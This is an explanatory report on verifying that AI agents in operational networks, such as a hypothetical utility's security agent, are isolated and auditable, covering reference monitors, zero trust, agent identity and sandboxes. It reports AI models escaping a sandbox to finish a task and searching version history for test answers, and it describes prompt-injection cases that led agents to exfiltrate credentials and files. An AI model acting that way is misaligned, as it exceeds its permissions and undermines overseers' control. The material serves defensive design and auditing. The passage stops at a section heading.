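# Verifying that AI agents in operational networks are isolated and auditable

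## What does it mean to isolate and audit an AI agent in a working network?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. Organisations run these agents in operational networks, the live networks that their services depend on, in places such as security operations centres and electricity and water utilities. An agent is isolated if it can reach and change only a stated set of systems and data. It is auditable if a reviewer can later establish what it did, under whose authority and with what result. Verification means checking both properties, along with the live monitoring of the agent, using evidence that an outside auditor or a regulator could examine, as well as the operator.

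Much of the theory is old, because computer security has dealt with untrusted programs on shared machines since the 1960s. The new element is a component that chooses its actions based on text it reads, some of it from strangers.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. It keeps no state between uses and changes nothing outside itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers added parts around the model and, within about three years, turned it into a system that acts.

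The main thing an agent adds to a model is a program that runs a loop. The program sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model replies with text that may contain a request to use a tool. The program carries out any such request, appends the result to the history and starts again. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this repeated calling of tools. A tool is any program, interface or service that the agent can call, including connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software and data. Many agents also have a memory, made up of files and notes that later sessions load. An agent in an operational network also needs credentials, the keys or tokens its tools use to log in to other systems.

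In this design, the model only produces text. Ordinary software turns the text into effects, and the credentials determine how far those effects can go. This is useful to a verifier because a check can be placed between the model's output and its effects. The coding agents and agent platforms that Li and colleagues examined have few such checks by default, and whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user's account. They searched today's agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had carried over intact, and 65, mostly protections, were missing.

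### The network, and an example

Many operational networks join two kinds of computer. Office IT handles email, documents and databases, while operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. The US standards institute NIST treats OT security as a separate discipline in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, revised in 2023. The main concern in an office is the confidentiality and integrity of data, but in OT, NIST puts human safety first and the physical process second. A technician may reboot a malfunctioning office computer, whereas operators plan OT outages days or weeks ahead, and a late response may be unacceptable. OT components often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and many older systems lack encryption, error logging or password protection.

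These differences limit what a verifier can do. An auditor cannot collect logs from a device that keeps none, install monitoring software where the vendor's service agreement forbids it, or test how an agent fails on a substation that is supplying a town. NIST also rules out any security measure that impairs safety. This applies to safeguards on agents too, because a check that delays an urgent command is a hazard.

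The example throughout is a hypothetical electricity utility. Its security team runs an agent that reads security alerts, queries the computers involved and can request that a computer be quarantined (cut off from the network). The loop program runs on one of the utility's servers, and an outside company hosts the model.

| Part of the agent | What it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reader (tool) | Reading alerts from the security monitoring system | No changes to alerts |
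| Computer query (tool) | Asking a computer for its running programs, recent logins and open connections | A fixed menu of queries; office computers and control-room workstations only |
| Quarantine request (tool) | Asking for the quarantine of one named computer | A duty analyst approves each request; for a control-room workstation the shift engineer must approve too; a separate service carries it out |
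| Case notes (memory) | Reading and writing notes on open incidents | One folder |
| Credential | Logging in to the three tools under the agent's own identity | Expires at the end of each shift |
| Outside connection | Exchanging text with the company that hosts the model | No other internet destination |

The agent has no permission to send commands to breakers or relays, change any log, or alter its own permissions. It requests quarantine rather than imposing it, because cutting off a control-room workstation at the wrong moment could leave the operators unable to monitor the grid.

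### Three claims that a test can refute

The claim that the agent is "isolated, monitored and auditable" is too vague to check until the utility splits it into three claims and says in advance what would show each to be false.

The isolation claim is that the agent can reach and change only what the table lists. The claim is false if the agent has a working path to anything else, even one it has never used, so a year of clean logs does not establish isolation. Suppose the case-notes folder is on a shared drive from which another system loads its settings. The agent could then change that system by writing notes, and the claim would be false even though each action was within the agent's permissions.

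A claim about monitoring needs time limits for seeing an action and responding to it. The utility might claim that every tool call appears on the duty analyst's screen within five seconds, and that the analyst can suspend the agent within one minute. Staff can test this in a drill by triggering harmless actions without warning and timing the response. An action refutes the claim if it never appears or appears only after its effect has become irreversible.

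The auditability claim is that a reviewer who was not present can tell from the record what the agent did, who authorised it and what happened. An evaluator can test this by comparing the record with a source the agent does not control. If the quarantine service disconnected a computer on Tuesday and the agent's record contains no matching request, the record is incomplete. The claim also fails if someone can alter an entry without leaving a trace, or if the agent and an analyst share an account, so that nobody can tell whose action an entry describes.

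None of the claims implies another. An agent may keep a perfect record of its actions while accessing systems it should never have reached, and a tightly confined agent may leave no record.

### Where failures come from

*How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confines its own agents. It sorts the risks by who or what initiates them.

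Some failures begin with a careless or malicious user. An employee might ask the agent to skip a check that slows the work down, or to run a destructive command the employee doesn't understand. The user doesn't need special access. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a scenario in which an insider asks a software-update agent to delete firewall logs along with its proper task.

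Others begin when the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) to finish a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Better models make fewer plain errors, but they also find more ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down, so it is unclear whether they reduce this risk.

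The remaining failures come from an outside attacker, who may use conventional attacks on the agent's software or prompt injection, which is placing text in the agent's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. Prompt injection works because the system's standing instructions, the user's request and the content of a retrieved file all reach the model as text, and nothing reliably separates instructions from data. The utility's agent is exposed because the alerts it handles may quote a file name or an email subject that an attacker wrote. An injected instruction might lead it to dismiss a real alert or request quarantine for a healthy computer.

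Filtering all instructions out of incoming text would not solve this because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents often need to take new instructions from what they read. Tool documentation, for example, is supposed to change an agent's behaviour, and an agent summarising a software fault report may rightly go on to read a second report on which the first depends. In their analysis, a useful change of plan differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the plan, and current agents have poor information about where instructions came from.

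Harmful behaviour can also have more than one source. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a task that contained an instruction to send credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the attacker's instruction arrived as an ordinary request from a legitimate user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect it. Blocking outgoing traffic or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped it, and neither measure depends on knowing who is at fault. This is a practical reason to define isolation as a limit on what the agent can do, whatever the cause.

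### Why an agent is harder to verify than ordinary software

Repeating tests and reading code work less well for checking AI agents than for checking ordinary programs. A tester can usually expect an ordinary program to give the same output for the same input, and an analyst can read its code to learn what it would do with inputs nobody has tried.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 recorded attempts. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its word choice, to zero did not remove the variation. Results on individual tasks vary more than overall scores do. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeated runs of 50 tasks gave differing results on 18% of the tasks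 for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. On another set of 87 tasks, one model passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five.

These studies measured task success, so their figures don't directly measure how often an agent oversteps its limits, but they do show that one successful run proves little. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines ambiguous instructions and differences in the agent's plan, as well as randomness, as causes of variation between runs. The differences in plans matter most to an auditor, because two runs may both close an alert correctly while accessing different computers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome from consistency of trajectory, the sequence of actions an agent takes, and notes that varying sequences complicate compliance audits.

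An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs, independently each time, has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row (0.99^100). At 300 alerts a day, the same agent would break the rule about three times a day. This calculation still overstates how much the tests show, because an attacker keeps trying inputs until one works instead of choosing them at random. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

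Reading the program also helps less, because an agent has no fixed program. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that it in effect composes a new one for each task, and the right permissions change with the task. An agent told to post a comment on one fault report needs write access to one text box. If it is next asked only to summarise the report, it should lose that access, but the model's input may already contain text from an untrusted page. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a probabilistic component, and recommend anchoring its decisions to deterministic information from outside the model.

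### The reference monitor

The standard for such an outside check comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that some legitimate user would be malicious and could write any program. To guard against that user, the study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted operations in each cell.

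The mechanism that does the comparing must meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can make it approve anything.
- The system must always invoke it. If some program is exempt, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson's second volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), equates this with being capable of proof.

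Anderson applied the test to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would also have failed the test, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely.

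Li and colleagues conclude that written rules, a common safeguard for agents, meet none of the three requirements. Suppose the utility's standing instructions to the model include "never query the payroll server". Other text in the model's input can override the rule, nothing forces the model to apply it before each action, and no one can analyse a large model completely enough to show that it always will. A query tool that rejects every computer missing from a fixed list is a different kind of safeguard, because an auditor can read its code. Human approval falls somewhere between the two. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those may have deserved approval, but the company also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

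A well-built monitor still leaves gaps. It governs only the actions that pass through it, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes rules for releasing high-risk actions, assumes that the deployment has no other paths, so each operator has to establish this separately. Permitted traffic can also carry hidden content, which *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) places outside its formal guarantees. And a monitor enforces whatever permissions it is given, so if the utility's agent requests quarantine for the wrong workstation, the request is still permitted and only the two approvers can catch the mistake.

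### Joining evidence to a claim

No single test covers all this, so a verifier needs a way to combine partial evidence. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its supporting evidence and assumptions. Anderson asked for something close to one before the term was common. To certify a computer, the Air Force would need a proof that the design was secure and a demonstration that the machine as built matched the design. The study also stated its assumptions: that the system identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protected the equipment, that communications were safe, and that the hardware worked.

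For the utility, one branch might begin with the claim that the agent cannot change anything on a control-room workstation without human approval. The supporting statements are that the query tool offers only read-only queries and that the quarantine service rejects any request without both approvals. A review of the tool's code and tests of the service can provide evidence for these statements, but that evidence is not enough, because the argument also assumes that the agent's credential opens nothing else on those workstations and that no forgotten network route leads to them. A later section completes the case.

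Writing down the assumptions lets others challenge them and shows how much a piece of evidence can support. If the utility hires specialists to look for a forgotten route and they find none, their report supports a claim about the routes they tried. The assumption that no others exist still needs its own evidence. Anderson made a similar point about "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into standard commercial systems and systems modified for security. Every such attempt he knew of had succeeded, but he wrote that if a team failed, one could say only that the system's security was unknown. He added that the results of such tests depended heavily on the team's skill and experience.

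## How does zero-trust architecture restrict an agent's access?

The utility's argument that its agent cannot change a control-room workstation without approval holds only if the agent's credential gives it no other access to those workstations and no forgotten route leads to them. Both conditions are doubtful on older networks, which rely on a firewall at the edge and let anyone who has logged in reach many systems inside. An attacker who gets past the firewall can then move easily from machine to machine.

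Zero trust is a security design that checks every request by identity and context and grants no access merely because a request comes from inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which NIST issued as Special Publication 800-207, sets out the standard model. The model assumes that an attacker is already on the network. It defines a "subject" requesting access as a person or a program, so it can include an AI agent.

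### The components

A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into two parts. The policy engine applies the organisation's rules and logs its decision. The policy administrator then opens or closes the path to the resource accordingly, and generates any token the subject needs for the session. These components communicate over a control plane, a channel separate from the one that carries application data.

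This is close to Anderson's reference monitor, spread across a network, and it has the same weakness because the enforcement point controls only what passes through it. Rose and colleagues compare the enforcement point to an airport checkpoint, where everyone who has reached the boarding area is treated as trusted. They call the area behind an enforcement point an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible. If the utility put one gateway in front of its whole control-room network, every workstation would share a zone, whereas a gateway in front of each tool would limit each zone to a single tool.

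The timing of access checks matters more for an agent than for a person. NIST defines zero trust in terms of per-request decisions, but one of its seven tenets grants access per session and allows the evaluation to have happened "sometime recently". That is reasonable for a clerk, whose loyalties are unlikely to change within a few minutes. An agent may read an attacker's text between calls, so the utility's gateway should evaluate access on every call.

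### One quarantine request, step by step

Suppose that at 02:10 the agent concludes from an alert that workstation 14 in the control room is running malicious software.

1. **Identity.** The loop program connects to the gateway in front of the quarantine service. Each side proves its identity to the other with a certificate.
2. **Request.** The gateway, which is the enforcement point, holds the request and forwards the details: which agent, on whose behalf, what action, which workstation.
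3. **Context.** The policy engine collects the other facts its rules need. In the NIST model these can include a report on whether the requesting machine has its patches and runs only approved software. If the agent's own server fails that check, the engine can refuse the request even though the identity is correct.
4. **Decision.** The rule for control-room workstations requires two approvals. The duty analyst and the shift engineer log in under their own accounts and approve on a screen that the agent cannot alter. The engine logs the decision.
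5. **Enforcement.** The policy administrator issues a token that permits one quarantine of workstation 14 within five minutes, and instructs the gateway to open the path. The gateway compares the token with the request, and the quarantine service disconnects the workstation.
6. **Expiry.** The token lapses and the gateway closes the connection. If the engineer withdraws approval before the service has acted, the administrator can order the gateway to close it early.

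The two people must approve the exact request, including which workstation to quarantine. If they approved only "a quarantine" and the agent chose the workstation afterwards, their approval would protect very little. When the agent's permission expires, the workstation stays disconnected until staff reconnect it through a separate procedure.

The design reduces reliability, because nobody can quarantine anything through the gateway while the policy engine is down. Rose and colleagues list disruption of service among the threats to a zero-trust network, along with subversion of the decision process. The utility therefore needs a manual way to cut off a workstation. Because this method bypasses the enforcement point, the utility has to restrict it to named staff and log its use.

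### Giving the agent its own identity

None of these steps works if the agent logs in as somebody else. People often give agents their personal and work credentials, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article on identity practices. If the utility's analyst did this, the log would no longer separate her actions from the agent's. Developers who run an agent locally under their own user account create the same problem and also give the agent all of the account's rights.

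A certificate is a file in which an issuing authority binds a name to a public key. A program shows that the name belongs to it by using the matching private key, which it never sends. When someone visits a website, normally only the site presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present one, so a tool can identify the calling program before it reads the request.

The network also needs a way to decide which program gets which certificate. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) names SPIFFE and SPIRE as one option. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs (workloads), and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE service on each machine checks attributes of any program that requests an identity, such as the account it runs under or the container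 image it came from. If these match an entry that administrators have registered, SPIRE issues the program a short-lived certificate and replaces it before it expires, so nobody has to store a long-lived password in a configuration file. The check is reliable only if the machine's operating system has not been compromised, which hardware attestation can help verify.

The utility's certificate identifies the loop program on the utility's own server, but not the model, which an outside company hosts and could update without any change to the certificate. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity should include, and whether that identity should be permanent or change with each task. An auditor would probably want it to include at least the model version, the standing instructions and the list of tools, since a change to any of them can change what the agent does.

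### Recording whom the agent acts for

An agent's own identity does not show who authorised its work. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access through tokens, can record this through an extension called token exchange. The agent sends an authorisation server two tokens, one that represents the person and one that represents the agent. If the server's rules let this agent act for this person, the server returns a new token that names the person as subject and the agent as actor. When the agent hands work to a sub-agent, another exchange can add the sub-agent and keep the first agent in the record. This recorded sequence of grants, from a person to an agent and on to any sub-agents or tools, is called a delegation chain.

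Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes delegation through such exchanges and notes that an agent may act for several people within one task. Each request therefore needs a token for the person the agent is acting for. With one token for the whole session, the record would not clearly show whom each request was made for.

An auditor should look at two details of the token exchange standard. First, it also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the person, so a tool that receives the token cannot tell that an agent is involved. Second, under the standard, tools base access decisions only on the person and the current agent, and earlier agents in the chain are listed for information only. A complete chain therefore shows how authority was passed along, but does not ensure that it was reduced at each step. NIST's article mentions Transaction Tokens,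 a specification that aims to carry the terms of an authorisation along a chain of calls so that each step passes on less authority.

At night, the utility's agent responds to alerts that no person sent it. In these cases, the subject of its tokens is the analyst who started it at the beginning of the shift. Her grant covers alerts, notes and queries, but each quarantine needs its own approvals.

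Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fortifying the Agentic Web* that OAuth's permissions are too coarse and static for agents, and propose a new architecture built on decentralised identifiers, which do not depend on a central authority. NIST's article stays with OAuth and points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension for describing a specific permission in detail. That seems enough for a token that allows a single quarantine of one workstation within one company. Agents that cross between organisations are a harder case, and Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources from their initial project.

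### A stolen token and a stolen key

In this design, the utility's agent has a credential that lasts for a shift and uses it only to prove its identity and obtain five-minute tokens, which give it access to the tools. A common shortcut is to give the agent an API key, a fixed secret that a service accepts from any caller, and replace it every 90 days.

If stolen at a random moment, the quarantine token has on average two and a half minutes left, and the API key has 45 days. At one call per second, the token allows 300 calls over its full five-minute lifetime, and the key allows about 7.8 million over 90 days. Scope may matter even more than time. According to NIST's article, API keys give broad access to a service and cannot be limited more finely. The quarantine token works only for one action on one workstation. Theft is also plausible, because people leave keys in configuration files and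 logs, and agents carry them across networks and tools.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key, so a copy of the token is useless without that key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

A short token lifetime helps much less if the attacker controls the agent's server. The attacker can then request a fresh token every five minutes under the agent's identity until somebody notices. Narrow scope still helps, because every new token carries the same limits.

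### NIST's project on agent identity

In the February 2026 concept paper, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, proposed applying existing identity standards to agents and publishing a practice guide with the implementation details. The work would cover how to distinguish agents from people, grant and enforce agents' rights, link agents to the users they act for, tie logged actions to agents' identities, and track where their prompts and data came from. One of the three possible use cases is an agent that analyses security information and takes or recommends action, as the utility's agent does.

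Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask, for example, how to establish least privilege (the smallest set of rights a task needs) when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions at deployment, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk outline by one of the paper's co-authors. One response, from a small company called Project Navi, proposed separate containers for an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner, with "leases" for individual capabilities.

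NIST had issued a separate request for information on agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports support in the responses for unique agent identities, narrowly scoped rights and revocation at machine speed. It also reports a consensus that NIST's general digital identity guidelines are a foundation but incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an identity standards body, wrote in its response that the infrastructure is still maturing and that users expect finer-grained results than existing deployments provide.

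*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have a distinct identity traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be kept in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

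In November 2026, the page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order.) The centre had released a summary of the comments and was taking feedback on a rolling basis, but it had not yet published the draft project description. A vendor that claims to meet "the NIST standard for agent identity" therefore has no finished standard to cite, and an auditor should ask which documents it means.

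### Agyn, a built example

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that combines several of these ideas. When a user starts a conversation, the platform launches a new instance of the agent for that user and task. The agent runs in one container, and the MCP servers that supply its tools run in others. Each container has its own file system and processes.

The Agyn platform places each secret only in the container that needs it, usually a tool server's, and never in the agent's container. If the utility used Agyn, the password for querying computers would be stored in the query tool's container. The agent could request a query, and the tool would log in and return the answer. An injected instruction to print the password would fail, because the password is neither in the model's input nor in any file in the agent's container.

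Agyn also gives each instance its own certificate at launch and sends its traffic to platform services through a private network that uses mutual TLS. The gateway extracts the identity and passes it on so that later services can identify the calling agent. Rules on the network deny everything that isn't explicitly allowed. By default, the platform stops an instance after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity.

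The agent's files are kept when its instance shuts down and carry over to the next one. This is useful for long tasks, but any text an attacker planted in the agent's notes would also carry over, to an instance with a new certificate. The containers also share a local network interface, so each tool server should check who is calling it.

Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or access unauthorised services. They support this with their design and their own feature comparison of five platforms, but report no results from attacks on the design. They list finer network policies and wider coverage of their permission system as unfinished. The claim about credentials also assumes that no tool returns a secret in its output, which a reviewer would have to check for each tool.

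Agyn defines each agent in code. The prompt, tools, secrets and limits are in files that staff can review and compare between versions, so an auditor can check the running system against an approved version.

### Checking the design

Testers should start with requests that the system ought to refuse. They should send these with a script that uses the agent's real credentials, and not by asking the agent to misbehave, since a refusal by the model would reveal nothing about the gateway. For the utility, with a spare workstation in place of a live one, the tests might include these:

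| Request | Expected result | What another result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Query the payroll server with a valid credential | Refusal | The list of permitted computers is wrong, or the tool ignores it |
| Quarantine the workstation with the analyst's approval only | Refusal | The two-person rule does not work |
| Use a token for workstation 14 on workstation 15 | Refusal | The gateway does not compare the token with the target |
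| Use yesterday's token | Refusal | The gateway does not enforce expiry |
| Call the quarantine service directly, without the gateway | No connection | A route bypasses enforcement |
| Quarantine the spare workstation with both approvals | Success | The system may refuse everything, so the other results mean little |

Testing the gateway can be far more complete than testing the model. If the query tool offers 12 queries and the network has 200 computers, a script can try all 2,400 combinations, and every refusal should appear in the log. A gateway with fixed rules should give the same results until somebody changes the rules, so the utility should repeat the tests after each change. NIST's practice guide on zero trust includes functional demonstrations for its example systems and a use case on services that call other services.

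The next check compares running agents with the registry of approved ones. The certificate authority's records, the list of running containers and the policy engine's log should all match the registry. Any running agent missing from it has not been reviewed. If a registered agent isn't running, its credential may be unused but still valid. According to NIST's article, agents can find such orphaned credentials and use them to gain further rights. An agent running under an employee's account won't appear in identity records, so the utility should also look for unexpected connections to companies that host models.

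To find bypass routes, engineers can check firewall rules and service settings for any path to a tool that avoids its gateway, including vendors' remote access and administrators' interfaces. They can also compare the quarantine service's log with the gateway's, since a disconnection with no matching gateway decision proves that someone used a bypass. Matching logs cannot rule out a bypass that no one has used, so engineers need to review the settings too.

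To test revocation, a tester suspends the agent in the middle of a task and records the time of the last call that any tool accepts. In one common design, a tool checks only a token's signature and expiry time, so a five-minute token keeps working for up to five minutes after the suspension. That would contradict the utility's claim that an analyst can suspend the agent within one minute. The utility has to use shorter-lived tokens or make the gateway check a list of suspended agents on every call. The tester should also try a connection that was already open, because mutual TLS checks certificates when a connection starts, and try any tokens that sub-agents received.

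### The confused deputy

A system can pass all of these tests and still do what an attacker wants. Norm Hardy described the basic problem in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that directory told the compiler to save some output under the file's name. The compiler had the right to change the file, so it overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used authority from one source to serve a request from another.

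A prompt injection, perhaps in an email subject, can lead an AI agent to request quarantine for a healthy office computer. The agent's certificate is genuine, it has permission to make the request, and the log is accurate. Zero trust checks the agent's identity and permissions, but not whether the computer needs to be quarantined.

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the whole new project. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project leaks the key. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, with no attacker involved.

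One response is to grant permissions per task. When the utility's agent opens an alert about one computer, it could receive a token that allows queries on that computer alone. The token's terms should come from the alert's structured fields, which the monitoring system fills in, not from free text that an attacker could have written. An injected instruction to examine the whole control room would then fail. But investigations often lead from one computer to the next, and a person or a rule must decide each time whether to extend the agent's access. A broader initial grant would reduce these interruptions but make more misuse possible.

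Asking a person to approve each extension leads to the loss of attention that Anthropic found. NIST's article compares the problem with attacks that flood users with login prompts until they approve one without thinking. Approving a plan once, before the agent starts, reduces the number of prompts, but the plan has to be specific enough for software to enforce.

Checks on tool arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, can be more precise. Adam and colleagues propose combining code analysis with sandboxes. Software analyses a tool's code and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or contacting the network. This analysis finds effects that the tool's description leaves out, but it cannot determine which file a future call will name. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual value when it is used, and the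 analysis confirms that the wrappers are in place. Before each call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the list of effects with the user's policy and sends the limits for that call, such as allowing the tool to write only inside the project folder.

In a preliminary test on one real tool server, the method correctly verified the use of sandboxes and found effects that lacked protection. However, developers have to rewrite their tools to use it, and its code analysis considers every possible run, so it can block harmless calls. The user also needs proof that a remote server is running the code that was analysed. Adam and colleagues assume that a correct policy already exists, written by a person or another model. This is the hardest requirement to meet for an agent whose tasks vary.

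As a simpler argument check, the utility's quarantine service could refuse any request unless the monitoring system has an open, high-severity alert for the same computer. A misleading email subject would then no longer be enough to get a computer quarantined. However, an attacker who could trigger such an alert on a healthy computer could still get it quarantined. The agent would also be unable to request quarantine for an infected computer that it discovered before the monitoring system flagged it.

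## How strong are sandboxes and network boundaries around an agent?

Gateways control what an agent does through its tools, but not code that the agent writes and runs itself, which can open files and network connections directly. Suppose the utility now lets its agent write short scripts, for example to search a month of login records for a pattern that none of the fixed queries covers. The utility then needs a place to run these scripts where a bad one can do little harm.

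That place is a sandbox, but the word covers products of very different strength. In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, georgebuilds complains that one team uses it for a container, another for a small virtual machine, and a third for a folder the agent can read but not change.

### What each type shares with its host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and network connections, which programs request through system calls. An attacker who exploits a serious flaw in the kernel can take over the whole machine, so a sandbox's strength depends partly on how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

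| Type | What it shares with the host | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, hardware and much of the file system | The kernel and the rules that restrict the process |
| Container | Kernel and hardware | The kernel, the container software and its settings |
| gVisor container | Hardware, and the host's kernel for a small set of calls | gVisor and the part of the kernel that it still uses |
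| Virtual machine | Hardware, divided up by a hypervisor | The hypervisor, its simulated devices and the processor |
| Separate computer | Only the cables, storage media and people that link it to other machines | Whatever crosses those links |

A process sandbox runs the code as an ordinary program, under rules about which files it may open and whether it may use the network. A container adds a private view of the files and running programs, but the host's kernel still handles every system call. *Your AI agent doesn't deserve root access*, from the software vendor Stacklok, points out that one successful attack on that kernel removes the container's boundary. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than the operating system that Anderson considered too large to analyse completely.

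gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. Code with full administrator rights inside the sandbox has no such rights on the host, according to Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*.

Code in a virtual machine runs on its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among the virtual machines, and the processor's memory protection keeps each one in its own memory. To escape, an attacker who controls the kernel inside still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in a simulated device, such as a virtual disk or display. Minimal virtual machines such as Firecracker leave out most of these devices, so there is less to attack.

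A separate computer gives the strongest separation because it shares neither kernel nor processor with other systems. People easily overstate this separation, since a machine with a cable to a package server is still on the network. If the machine is disconnected, someone has to carry data in and results out, which is too slow for an agent that responds to alerts during the night.

None of these types limits what code may send over a connection that the operator has left open. Perot and Chen ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and had one of them take a screenshot of a web page. The chat window could not display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. gVisor had worked as designed, but if the screenshot had shown a control-room display, the utility would have lost control of the image.

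*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, lists three controls as mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the agent's working folder, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere. It recommends a separate kernel but does not require one.

### Anthropic's three designs

In its account of May 2026, Anthropic describes a different kind of sandbox for each of three products.

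On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, code runs in a gVisor container on the company's own servers, and its files last for one session. The code cannot access the user's computer, so it also cannot work on the files there.

Claude Code runs on a developer's machine in a process sandbox that lets code read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic introduced this sandbox. Because code can read files, protecting any passwords stored in them depends on the network block. Another weakness is that a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the restrictions, so an injected instruction or a tired user's click can let a command run without them.

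Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval and chose a full virtual machine. The machine can access a folder the user selects and a settings folder, while login credentials stay outside. At first the agent's loop also ran inside the machine, but any fault in starting the machine made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the loop out and kept code execution inside.

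It also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit there, and let administrators decide which ones to allow. An auditor who is told that an agent "runs in a virtual machine" should ask which parts of the agent run there. The virtual machine's isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring activity inside it.

The failures that Anthropic reports were in the software around these sandboxes. Claude Code, for example, read a project's settings while starting up, before the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder. A stranger's project could therefore run commands without the user's consent.

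In Cowork, the weak part was a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. Anthropic had written it to enforce the egress allowlist, the list of outside destinations that the sandbox may contact. The list included Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access its models, because Cowork cannot work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files through that API to an account the attacker controlled. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's address was on the list.

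Across all three products, the hypervisors, gVisor and the system-call filters held. Anthropic concludes that operators should be most wary of custom components, since the established ones have survived years of attacks. The advice is sensible, but it rests on one company's account of its own incidents. The attackers had easier routes and did not need to break a hypervisor, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well one would resist a determined attempt.

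### Why an allowlist grants capabilities

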